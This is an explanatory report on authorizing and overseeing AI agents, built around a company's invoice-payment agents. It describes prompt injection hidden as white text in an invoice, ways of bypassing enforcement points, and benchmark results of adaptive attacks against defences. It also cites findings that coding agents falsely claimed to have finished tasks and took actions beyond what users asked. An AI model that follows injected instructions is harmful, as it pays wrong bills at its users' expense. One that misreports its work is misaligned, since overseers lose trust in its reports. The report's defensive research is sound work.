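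The delay is another reason for the same choice. AID-Guard, an unoptimised prototype, adds about 3.9 seconds to each action, or 65 minutes to a thousand actions in a row. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, measured a median of 53 milliseconds for a simpler check on each tool call, or 53 seconds for a thousand calls.

Uchibeke also offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could talk an agent into breaking its rules. Attackers succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. Fast checks are therefore of little use if the rules allow almost everything.

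### Who writes the rules

Good rules require knowledge that is split among several people. The security team knows what the company forbids, the owner of the payment service knows what each call does, and the employee knows today's task. Progent combines some of this knowledge by applying fixed company rules before task-specific ones, so task rules can't override a company prohibition.

Writing every rule by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent and adds that malicious text in a tool's output could lead the model to loosen the rules. The solver's check addresses the second problem only if whoever reviews the expansions is willing to refuse some.

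Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps apply a rule from authority to change it. The agent can look up supplier 118's bank account in the supplier register. If an invoice lists a new account for payment, that is a request to change the rules, which an invoice has no authority to do.

Rules can also fit the agent's plan perfectly and still be too broad. Suppose the invoice agent could read scanned bills with software on the company's own server or send them to an outside service. The second plan needs permission to disclose invoices, but the task doesn't. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent first look for a good enough plan $\pi$ with

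$$A(\pi) \subseteq G,$$

where $A(\pi)$ is the set of permissions that the plan needs and $G$ is what the current grant allows. The agent should ask for more only if it finds no such plan.

### Calls that bypass the enforcement point

An enforcement point can refuse only the calls that pass through it. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its outside tools. This requires no change to the agent, but Progent then cannot check calls to the agent's built-in tools. Developers can cover those calls by adding Progent to the agent's code.

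Even a check inside the agent can miss some actions. A coding agent that is allowed to run shell commands can use one to contact a cloud provider directly. A rule that allows the shell tool in general would let that request through, even if the rules for the provider's own tools would block it. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that work at a lower level, by intercepting a browser's web requests or confining the programs that run tools. These systems cover more of the routes an agent can use, but it is harder to tell from a raw web request that it will pay a supplier.

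Tong and colleagues require a company to list every credential, address and program that could cause a protected action. Their prototype checked all 39 items on its own list, but it can't discover routes missing from the list, and its guarantees don't cover them.

The most practical defence is to deny the agents access to the payment service's credentials, as AID-Guard does, so a call that bypasses the gateway has no usable key. A forgotten key, such as the finance director's in the shared folder, would still work, so the service also has to refuse every order that doesn't come through the gateway.

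## Testing whether an action serves the task that was given

Suppose the company has built everything described so far. Its agents have attested identities, its tokens name the employee and both agents, and a gateway checks each order against the grant. Then supplier 118 sends a file with two invoices. Invoice 2207, for $4,200, is due. The company disputes invoice 2198, for $4,900. The file also contains a claim, in white text on a white page, that 2207 is on hold and that the accounts department has agreed to pay 2198 first.

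The employee can't see the sentence, but the invoice agent reads it along with the amounts. If the agent acts on it, the order still passes every identity check and stays within the grant, and the company pays a bill it meant to contest.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* includes failures in which a system correctly authorizes and carries out a valid instruction that still violates what the person wanted. Surapani and colleagues find the same gap in cloud providers' controls, which can establish that an agent may call a service but not that a particular call serves the current user's task. Narrower permissions only partly help. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) points out that limiting what an agent may do doesn't determine whether it should use a permission at a given moment.

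### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

The company could require the payment agent to attach a reason to each order, but that reason wouldn't be independent evidence that the order serves the task. An agent misled by a poisoned file would probably still write "paying the invoice that is due, as requested", because it would base the reason on that same file. The reasons may still be useful in a log and may expose crude mistakes.

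Agents also give false accounts of their work when nobody is attacking them. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of confirmed safety incidents involving coding agents, counted 133 cases of deception in bug-fixing and explanation tasks alone. Agents that couldn't finish a task often claimed they had finished it. Since the study covers only incidents, it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

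Better evidence comes from things the agent can't rewrite, such as the employee's original request, the origin of each value in the order, and records of the agent's past behaviour. Even this evidence leaves some doubt. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that "verified" hides the difference between following the rules, such as staying under budget, and doing what the user wanted. An authorization decision contains only an estimate of the user's intent. Users' later corrections are imperfect evidence because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out.

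### Comparing each action with the request

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, test whether each action contributes to something the user asked for. In the invoice case, their system would work like this:

1. A language model extracts the tasks from the employee's message: review the invoices and pay one that is due.
2. It extracts every instruction from later messages, including the agent's plans, its tool calls and any text that the tools return.
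3. It scores, from 0 to 1, how much each instruction helps with each of the employee's tasks.
4. If an instruction's scores add up to 0, Task Shield flags it and reminds the agent of the employee's tasks. If the instruction is a tool call, Task Shield also blocks it.

In symbols, an instruction $e$ fails if

$$\sum_{t \in T} c(e,t) = 0,$$

where $T$ is the set of the user's tasks and $c(e,t)$ is the score. An instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger should score 0. An instruction to pay invoice 2198 probably wouldn't, because paying an invoice is part of the task.

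Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, make the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything an outsider could have written. (The system has no connection with the Drift chat agent.) It works as follows:

1. A planner turns the request into a short sequence of tool calls, here `read_invoices` and then `create_payment`. It also writes a checklist for the arguments, including which ones should come from earlier results.
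2. A validator compares each call the agent proposes with the plan and the checklist.
3. If a call departs from the plan but only reads data, the validator allows it. If the call changes data or contacts somebody, a language model judges whether it fits the request. If it doesn't, DRIFT asks the user.
4. An isolator removes instructions that conflict with the request from each tool's results before they enter the agent's memory.

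The last step covers attacks that don't change any tool call, such as text telling a travel agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer.

The researchers added these parts one at a time and tested them on AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. Without an attack, an unprotected agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 63.6% of tasks. The fixed plan reduced successful attacks from 30.7% to 2.1% but cut completed tasks to 43.2%. Adding the validator raised completed tasks to 58.5% and successful attacks to 5.4%. Adding the isolator then lowered completed tasks to 57.3% and successful attacks to 1.4%.

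The plan gives limited protection in the invoice case. The employee didn't say which bill was due, so the checklist can only require that the invoice number and amount come from the invoices, and an order for invoice 2198 meets that requirement.

### Tracking where each value came from

Information-flow tracking labels data with its origin and keeps the label attached as the agent uses the data. CaMeL, a 2025 design, does this with two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the process:

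1. A planner model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A quarantined model reads the outside material and extracts values from it. It can't send instructions back to the planner.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

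For the invoice review, the program might be:

```python
files = read_invoices()
due = extract(files, "supplier, number and amount of the invoice due")
account = supplier_register(due.supplier)
create_payment(account, due.number, due.amount)
```

The planner never reads the hidden sentence, so that sentence can't add a line that emails the supplier list. If the policy accepts bank accounts only from the supplier register, the payment can't use an account number taken from an invoice.

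But the sentence can still mislead the quarantined model into returning invoice 2198. The bank account also depends partly on the invoice, since the program used the invoice to select the supplier to look up. A policy that rejects every value influenced by an invoice would therefore block all invoice payments, while one that accepts any account returned by the register lets the contents of the invoice determine which approved supplier is paid.

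*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python is awkward for this purpose. Features such as dynamic typing make a program hard to analyse in advance, which weakens any guarantee about where information can flow.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Fides, a system from Microsoft. It gives each piece of data one label for confidentiality and another for integrity, meaning whether the source is trusted. When the agent combines data $a$ and $b$, the result gets the label

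$$\ell(a) \sqcup \ell(b),$$

where $\ell$ is a label and $\sqcup$ chooses the stricter restriction. Combining trusted and untrusted data thus gives an untrusted result. Once the agent has read an invoice, everything it proposes is untrusted, and the policy can forbid it to make payments.

To avoid this, Fides can store the invoice in a variable and show the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents. This is enough for a task such as forwarding the newest invoice to an accountant, because the same tool calls are correct whatever the invoice says. If the task is to find the bill that is due, the contents must be read. A quarantined model can read them and return an answer in a fixed format, such as a date or a number, which leaves little room for hidden instructions.

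Fides stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo when it enforced appropriate policies. When the policy checks were off, practical attacks could get through every design the researchers examined, including Fides, so the protection depends on good policies. Fides with policies enforced completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3% when the policies were off.

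### What an invoice may decide

Tracking shows that a value came from an invoice, but the company still has to decide what an invoice may be used to decide. Zhou and Zhang's distinction between applying a rule and changing it is useful here, because a source may be used to make a choice within the grant but not to widen the grant.

On that basis, the company could give each of its sources a role:

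| Source | What it may settle | What it may not change |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | The task, within the employee's own permissions | The company's limits |
| An invoice | Its own number, amount and due date | The supplier's bank account, or the status of another invoice |
| The supplier register | Which bank account belongs to supplier 118 | Which bills the company has agreed to pay |
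| The company's ledger | Whether a bill is due, paid or disputed | The employee's spending limit |

Under these rules, the hidden sentence can't authorize a hold on invoice 2207 or establish what the accounts department has agreed. If the payment service also checked the ledger, it would find that invoice 2198 is in dispute and refuse the order. This check works without anyone detecting the injection, but only if the ledger is up to date and the agent can't edit it.

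A restricted answer format doesn't replace these roles. Zhou and Zhang point out that a source limited to answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release could still cause a leak if it has no right to approve anything. A company can also delegate some decisions in advance, for example by letting an agent follow instructions in a manager's task list that stay within a fixed set of actions.

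### Learning an agent's normal behaviour

A behavioural monitor looks for departures from what an agent usually does, much as a typing monitor does for a person. It first records the agent's tool calls over a trial period, including their order, amounts and recipients. Then it estimates how likely each new call is in context, and raises an alarm or pauses the agent when a call is too unlikely.

One simple measure is the surprise of an action $a$ after the previous action $b$,

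$$s = -\log_2 P(a \mid b).$$

Suppose that in 1,000 past runs, after reading an invoice, the agent checked the supplier register 950 times, opened an old contract 49 times and opened a file of keys once. These actions have surprise scores of about 0.1, 4.4 and 10. With a threshold of 8, the monitor would let the agent open the contract but stop it from opening the file of keys.

A monitor like this might have flagged the coding agent's search through unrelated files at PocketOS. It would be much less useful against the hidden sentence, because paying invoice 2198 involves the usual tools, a familiar supplier and an ordinary amount. A new model version may also change the agent's behaviour suddenly and set off many false alarms. If the company retrains the monitor on recent behaviour to stop these alarms, the monitor may learn to treat an attacker's gradual changes as normal.

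Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, that general monitoring may detect an anomaly but typically doesn't show whether the cause was an unclear request, a malicious document or a limit that one agent failed to pass on to another.

### Early tests, and attacks that adapt

The early results for comparing actions and tracking values look very good. These are from AgentDojo with its standard attack, a fixed text that somebody wrote by hand:

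| System and model | Successful attacks, without and with it | Tasks completed under attack, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task Shield, GPT-4o | 47.7% and 2.1% | 50.1% and 69.8% |
| DRIFT, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% and 1.4% | 48.3% and 50.9% |
| CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% and 0% | 48.3% and 35.4% |

The DRIFT paper measured both its own system and CaMeL. In Task Shield's banking tests, which are closest to the invoice case, 6.3% of attacks still succeeded.

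These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones tested and a fixed attack is too easy a test. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute reported that new attacks on an AgentDojo agent had raised the attacks' success rate from 11% to 81%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences using software that rewrites an attack several times, guided only by whether earlier versions succeeded.

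PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. DRIFT was more resistant to adapted attacks, which succeeded 6.4% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 1.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5, but it also reduced the tasks Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced completed tasks the most on four of the five models. None of the ten defences learns an agent's normal behaviour, so there is no comparable figure for that approach.

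### Newer models and small changes

Newer models resist crude attacks quite well without added defences. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these models also resist attacks that stay close to the user's task. In one banking task, the user asks for a regular payment of 50. A crude attack tells the agent to change the user's password. A subtler one moves the payment date by a day, and a more directly harmful one raises the amount to 51.

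The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on AgentDojo:

| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect version of the task | Harmful version of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |

An attack counted as successful if the agent made the wrong tool call, whether or not the call had further effects. The unrelated goals had a different success test, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable. Still, the results are worrying for checks based on the user's request, because actions close to the task are also the most likely to pass them.

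Other tests from 2026 give very different rates. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) found that attacks fully succeeded in 5.6% of 14,560 runs of DeepSeek's agent software. *INFUSE* (2026) found an average of 19.6% across mostly older models, and newer ones weren't consistently safer. Attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

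*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports the highest rates of successful injection, in tests of coding agents that control physical devices. Injected instructions succeeded in 81.8% to 90.9% of cases across five settings, including three with GPT-6 Astra. Those percentages match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so the sample may be very small, and moving a robot arm is quite different from an enterprise task such as paying a bill. Still, the results suggest that a more capable model won't necessarily resist injection in an unfamiliar setting.

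### The authorization-execution gap

Wu and colleagues define the authorization-execution gap as the difference between what a person intends to authorize and what an agent does. They attribute it to incomplete instructions, outside content that the agent treats as instructions, and limits that get lost when agents divide the work.

In the main example, Alice asks for an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. One agent chooses an 8:00 departure, and a second picks an economy ticket listed at $235. A booking service then adds $28 in taxes and seat fees without checking Alice's budget. Each step looks acceptable by itself, but Alice pays $263, which is over her limit.

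They conclude that a company can't check authority only at the start, and propose five checks during the work:

- Before planning, look for missing limits, exceptions and stopping conditions.
- When outside content arrives, establish whether it has the user's authority.
- Before each action, compare it with the scope of the task.
- Before saving anything to memory, record where it came from.
- When passing work to another agent, check that the combined result stays within the original limits.

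There is a strong case for continuing checks after a task starts. A check of the employee's request for an invoice review could not have found a sentence in a file that the agent hadn't opened yet.

Tracing each failure to its source is harder than Wu and colleagues suggest. They blame the $263 fare on limits lost between agents, but they also say that Alice never made clear whether $250 meant the listed fare or the final charge. If she meant the listed fare, the agents did nothing wrong. To choose between these explanations, an investigator has to know what Alice intended, which Wu and colleagues say an agent can't observe directly.

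The third check has the same problem. It compares an action with the agent's interpretation of the scope, so an agent that misunderstood the request can pass. A rule that the final charge must be below $250 would have stopped the booking without any diagnosis, but it might also have blocked a fare that Alice would have accepted.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) raises another limitation, which is that the gap describes what happens while an agent is running, but a company can find and remove excess authority before then. PocketOS's token could delete production data long before the coding agent found it. Wu and colleagues also offer no experiment showing that their five checks reduce failures. They acknowledge that they haven't discovered a new kind of attack, and their main contribution is a way to organise known failures and choose defences.

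### Vague requests, new plans and harmless steps

Checking an action against the user's request works best when the request is precise. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose that submitting a task should authorize only the specific operations it implies, such as sending $100 to Bob, rather than transfers in general. The employee's request doesn't specify an invoice, so it doesn't yet imply a specific payment.

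Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify everything, requests that leave details to a file (such as "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt"), and requests that leave the action itself open (such as doing everything on a to-do list). With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded on 17.3% of fully specified requests and 54.2% of those that left the action open. An attacker can write the injection as another item on the to-do list, so it doesn't need to look like an attack.

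DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% for all three kinds of request. But for many of the open requests, it planned only calls that read data, so it couldn't have completed a to-do list that required a payment. Jia and colleagues recognise the same problem in their Task Shield paper. If the user asks an agent to complete a to-do list, the tasks come from the list, so the checker can't reject them merely because the user never mentioned them.

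An agent may also have good reason to change its plan. It may find an instruction on a checkout page to log in before paying, or learn from a supplier's message that an invoice has moved to another folder. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by keeping the agent to its first plan and ignoring outside instructions.

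AgentDyn has 60 longer tasks, each of which requires new planning and includes at least one helpful instruction from outside. Li and colleagues tested DRIFT and other defences on it, and all of them did poorly. CaMeL completed no tasks, and simple measures such as repeating the user's request let more than 35% of attacks succeed. DRIFT had the best balance of security and completed tasks, but its developers still see a large gap between current defences and practical use.

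A harmful result can also come from steps that each serve the task. Suppose the price on invoice 2207 looks wrong. The invoice agent opens an old contract, sees that a rival supplier charges less, and emails supplier 118 to ask about the difference. Reading the contract and writing to the supplier are each reasonable, but together they reveal one supplier's prices to another. Both steps could easily pass a comparison with the request. CaMeL or Fides could block the email if the company had labelled the contract confidential.

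Those labels wouldn't have prevented Alice's $263 booking, because her fare and fees came from legitimate sources and only the total was too high. To catch that, the booking service would have needed her budget and a rule for which charges counted toward it.

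## Asking a person to approve an action

The booking service could have asked Alice whether her $250 limit included taxes and fees, which no automatic check could determine. Similarly, the company can ask the accounts employee to confirm a payment before it goes out. Zhou and Zhang distinguish such approvals from the grant that starts a task. An approval is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or extends the grant.

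### What an approval has to contain

Suppose the hidden sentence has misled the invoice agent, and the payment agent is about to pay the disputed invoice, 2198. The employee's phone shows "The payment agent wants to create a payment. Allow?" The employee is expecting a payment, so they tap "Allow", and the company pays the wrong bill.

Naming the invoice in the prompt doesn't help if the order can still change. If the employee approves $4,200 for invoice 2207 and the system records only a yes, the agent can then send an order for $4,900 and invoice 2198. To count as authorization for a payment, the approval has to be tied to all of these details:

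| Part of the approval | In the invoice case | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay invoice 2207 | The agent pays invoice 2198 |
| Amount and recipient | $4,200 to supplier 118's registered account | Someone changes the amount or the account |
| Requesting agent | The payment agent, working for the invoice agent | A different agent uses the approval |
| Expiry and number of uses | Ten minutes, once | The agent pays again next week |
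| Proof of who answered | A signature from the employee's own key | The agent, or a colleague at the laptop, clicks "Allow" |

Step-up authentication provides only the last of these. The prompt also has to come from software that the agent can't influence, because a misled agent could describe the payment for invoice 2198 as one for 2207. Even an accurate prompt helps only if the employee knows about the dispute, so the prompt should also show the invoice's ledger entry.

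### Approval tied to one operation

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, bind each approval to a specific operation and keep the credential away from the agent. A separate program, the custodian, holds the credential for the payment service and carries out approved orders. For a single payment, the protocol works like this:

1. The payment agent sends its usual order, with a reference in place of the credential. The reference gives the agent no authority.
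2. Software outside the agent turns the order into a standard description, $o$. This contains the type of action, the credential to use, the details of the payment, who may carry it out, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses. The custodian adds a random number, $r$, that works only once.
3. The employee's device displays the description. The employee approves it with a passkey, a signing key that they unlock with a fingerprint or PIN. The device signs

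$$\beta = H(\text{label} \,\|\, r \,\|\, H(o)),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and the label is fixed text that marks the message as an approval.

4. The custodian recalculates $\beta$ from the description it received, and checks the signature and expiry time.
5. The custodian makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

If anyone changes 2207 to 2198 after step 3, $H(o)$ changes, so the signature no longer matches and the custodian refuses. Using the passkey also produces a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the stored credential, so an intruder who copies the custodian's files can't use the credential in them.

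The signature protects only what the description contains. If the company leaves out the bank account, an attacker could change it after the employee approves. The standard fields don't name the requesting agent, so the company would have to add it to the payment details. The facts behind an approval can also change after it is given, for instance if the supplier's account changes a minute later, so AID-Guard's second check just before payment is still useful.

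Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the custodian will carry out a dangerous order if the employee approves an accurate description of it. Their software adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the time the employee spends reading and deciding. They list how much of a burden approvals would be under realistic workloads as an open question.

### Approval on the employee's phone

CIBA, short for Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, is an older standard that sends the request to a person's phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, give examples such as a bank teller identifying a customer and a shopper authorising a payment at a till. With an agent, it would work like this:

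1. The payment agent's application asks the company's identity provider for approval. It identifies the employee and the permission it wants, such as `payments:create`, and may include a short message.
2. The identity provider authenticates the application and returns a request number with a time limit, which is two minutes in the standard's example.
3. The identity provider contacts the employee's phone. The employee authenticates there and approves or refuses.
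4. After an approval, the application receives an access token, and the agent uses it to pay.

This suits agents because the employee doesn't have to be at the laptop. But the message is optional, and its main purpose is to show that the phone and another screen belong to the same transaction. The standard's example is the code "W4SCT", which contains no amount or supplier. An agent running on a server may have no second screen to show the code on.

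The agent can also change an argument after approval more easily than with SUDP. If the token carries only `payments:create`, the agent can put "invoice 2207" in the message and then pay invoice 2198. The company could prevent this by using Rich Authorization Requests to include the payment details in the CIBA request, displaying those details on the phone and having the payment service enforce them.

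Some versions of the standard are stricter. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires the message to be included and to state the purpose in readable form, but this rule applies to sharing identity details, not to payments. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* adapts CIBA to financial services, with payments in mind.

CIBA also has an optional defence against unwanted prompts, which requires the employee to give the application a secret code before it can contact their phone. The application must not store this code and has to ask for it each time, so the defence is of little use to an agent that works while the employee is away.

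### How people respond to repeated requests

Long before AI agents, security researchers found that people often ignore permission requests. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues reported that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Authentication fatigue attacks exploit the same tendency by sending repeated login prompts. One succeeded against an Uber contractor in September 2022.

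In its August 2026 blog post, NIST warns of "consent fatigue" and compares it to these login attacks. When agents ask too often, people learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving, which undermines the accountability that approval is meant to provide. NIST also warns about requests for information. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent ask the user for more input during a task, and an agent could use this to ask for a password, although the protocol's guidelines advise against requesting sensitive information this way.

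Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest measurements. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because most requests are probably harmless. In a separate experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

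The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for using the classifier by default. Low stakes don't explain why testers caught fewer commands later in a session, but those who saw many prompts may have differed from those who saw few.

People who review finished code written by agents show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's work and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. The reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which suggests habit as well as growing trust.

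People describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

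Staying involved doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily noticed a defect when it made a test fail, but when the tests passed they often missed it and remained highly confident. Paying invoice 2198 is more like the second case, because the bank would accept the payment without any error.

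Poor prompts make user approval less reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent on the web were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks. However, they focused on the path the agent chose and noticed less of the rest of the page.

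### Approving a plan in advance

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users could barely control. Asking people to approve a plan is one way to prompt them less often while leaving the decision to them. NIST points to approved "flight plans" as a possible remedy for consent fatigue, and SUDP lets a person sign an ordered list of operations all at once.

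People seem to take plans more seriously than individual requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. This doesn't show that they reject the right plans, and they may reject more plans simply because each one contains more choices.

In the invoice case, a plan to "read the invoices and pay the one that is due" doesn't name an invoice, so approving it wouldn't stop a payment for 2198. The employee could approve the reading in advance and confirm the exact payment once the agent has chosen an invoice. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than only at the end.

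### Reusable rules and learned preferences

A person can also set standing rules, such as always allowing an agent to read invoices, requiring it to ask before spending money, and never letting it delete files. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

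| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user sets allow, ask or never rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The rules performed worst mainly because users avoided firm decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, users had approved 133 when asked. Yet these users felt as much in control as those in the other groups.

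Yan's study covered one scripted day, with no real money at stake and only four broad categories of rules. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the random assignment, although the original sample gave a similar result. More specific rules might work better. For example, a company could allow payments of up to $500 to established suppliers and ask a person to approve larger ones, provided it also limits the total so that an attacker can't split a large payment into small ones.

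Broad "allow" rules let an agent take too many actions without a person's approval. A rule that allows any Python program is almost as broad as one that allows everything. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Software could learn a user's preferences from past decisions instead. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue. If someone approves 97% of requests, a program that always predicts "allow" will be right 97% of the time but never stop a dangerous action. Predicting a user's choices accurately is therefore weak evidence that the program is safe.

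### Asking only about costly or irreversible steps

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The system blocks forbidden actions, allows harmless ones, and asks a person to approve the rest. For the invoice task, it could let the agents read invoices, block them from editing bank details, and ask the employee to approve only the payment.

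Another way to reduce prompts is to confine the agent to a sandbox and let it act freely inside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Sandboxing works for editing files, but a payment has to take effect outside the sandbox.

A model that decides which actions need a person's approval makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond the user's request. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated a vague instruction or an earlier approval as consent. A company makes the same mistake when it treats a yes to "Allow this payment?" as approval for any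 payment.

Yan's separate classifier sorted tools by their descriptions. It missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

Paying a supplier is hard to reverse, so a fixed rule can send every payment to the employee for approval without using a classifier. Automatic screening can handle less predictable actions, such as shell commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

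### Who is responsible for an approved mistake?

Supporters of human approval argue that it makes somebody accountable. The employee knows the suppliers, has authority to spend the money and can refuse. If they sign the exact order, the company can later trace it to their key, so they can't easily claim that the agent acted alone.

One objection to asking for approval is that, once approving becomes a habit, it only shifts the blame to the employee. A signature shows that someone used the employee's key to approve an order, but not that the employee understood it. If the company sends an employee hundreds of prompts a day and then holds them responsible for the one they missed, it protects itself from blame more than it protects its money. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system over which they had little control.

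An employee's approval is weak evidence of responsibility when prompts are frequent and vague. It is better evidence when requests are rare, the employee can see the amount, supplier and ledger entry, and refusing doesn't count against them. The company can test whether the approval process works by occasionally inserting a harmless but clearly wrong payment request and counting how many people reject it. *Habituation at the Gate* also recommends rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

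If employees miss most of the test payments, managers who keep relying on their approval know it isn't working and should share responsibility for the next wrong payment.

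## Withdrawing authority from work already started

Suppose the employee approves the $4,200 payment for invoice 2207 at 13:55, and the payment agent queues the order in the payment service for the 15:00 run. At 14:00 the warehouse reports that the goods arrived damaged. The employee cancels the task, an administrator revokes the payment agent's token, and the agent's process ends. All three steps succeed, but at 15:00 the payment service takes the order from its queue and pays the supplier.

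Every component worked as designed. Cancelling changed the task's status, ending the process stopped one program, and revoking the token prevented anyone from presenting it again. But the payment service had checked the token when it accepted the order at 13:55, and didn't need it again at 15:00. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that these three signs of success, even together, don't show that the withdrawn authority has stopped having effects.

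### What can outlive the agent

| What remains | In the invoice case | Why the three steps can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | The order waiting for the 15:00 run | The service checked the token when the order entered the queue |
| Scheduled job | A nightly retry of failed payments | The scheduler starts it with its own credential |
| Derived credential | A token for the supplier's system, obtained by exchange | Revoking the original token may leave this one valid |
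| Reservation | Money the bank has set aside for the payment | Completing the payment may require no new check |
| Accepted operation | A transfer the bank is already processing | The bank works from its own records |
| Delegated task | A helper agent confirming the delivery | The helper runs elsewhere and may not hear of the cancellation |

The cleanup needed depends on how far the task has progressed. According to Zhu and Wang, a company can often simply discard a task that an agent has only proposed. A task that a service has accepted may already have put messages in a queue, and a running task may have passed credentials to other agents. A task that is nearly finished may complete before the cancellation takes effect.

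### Cancellation is only a request

Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool server can answer a slow request with a task number, which the agent's software uses to check progress or cancel. Tasks first appeared in the November 2025 version of the protocol and became an extension in the July 2026 version, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation but not to stop the work. The task may still show as "working" afterwards, and may end as "completed". The agent's software may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, without checking again, so a payment it tried to cancel could go through undetected even if the software followed the rules.

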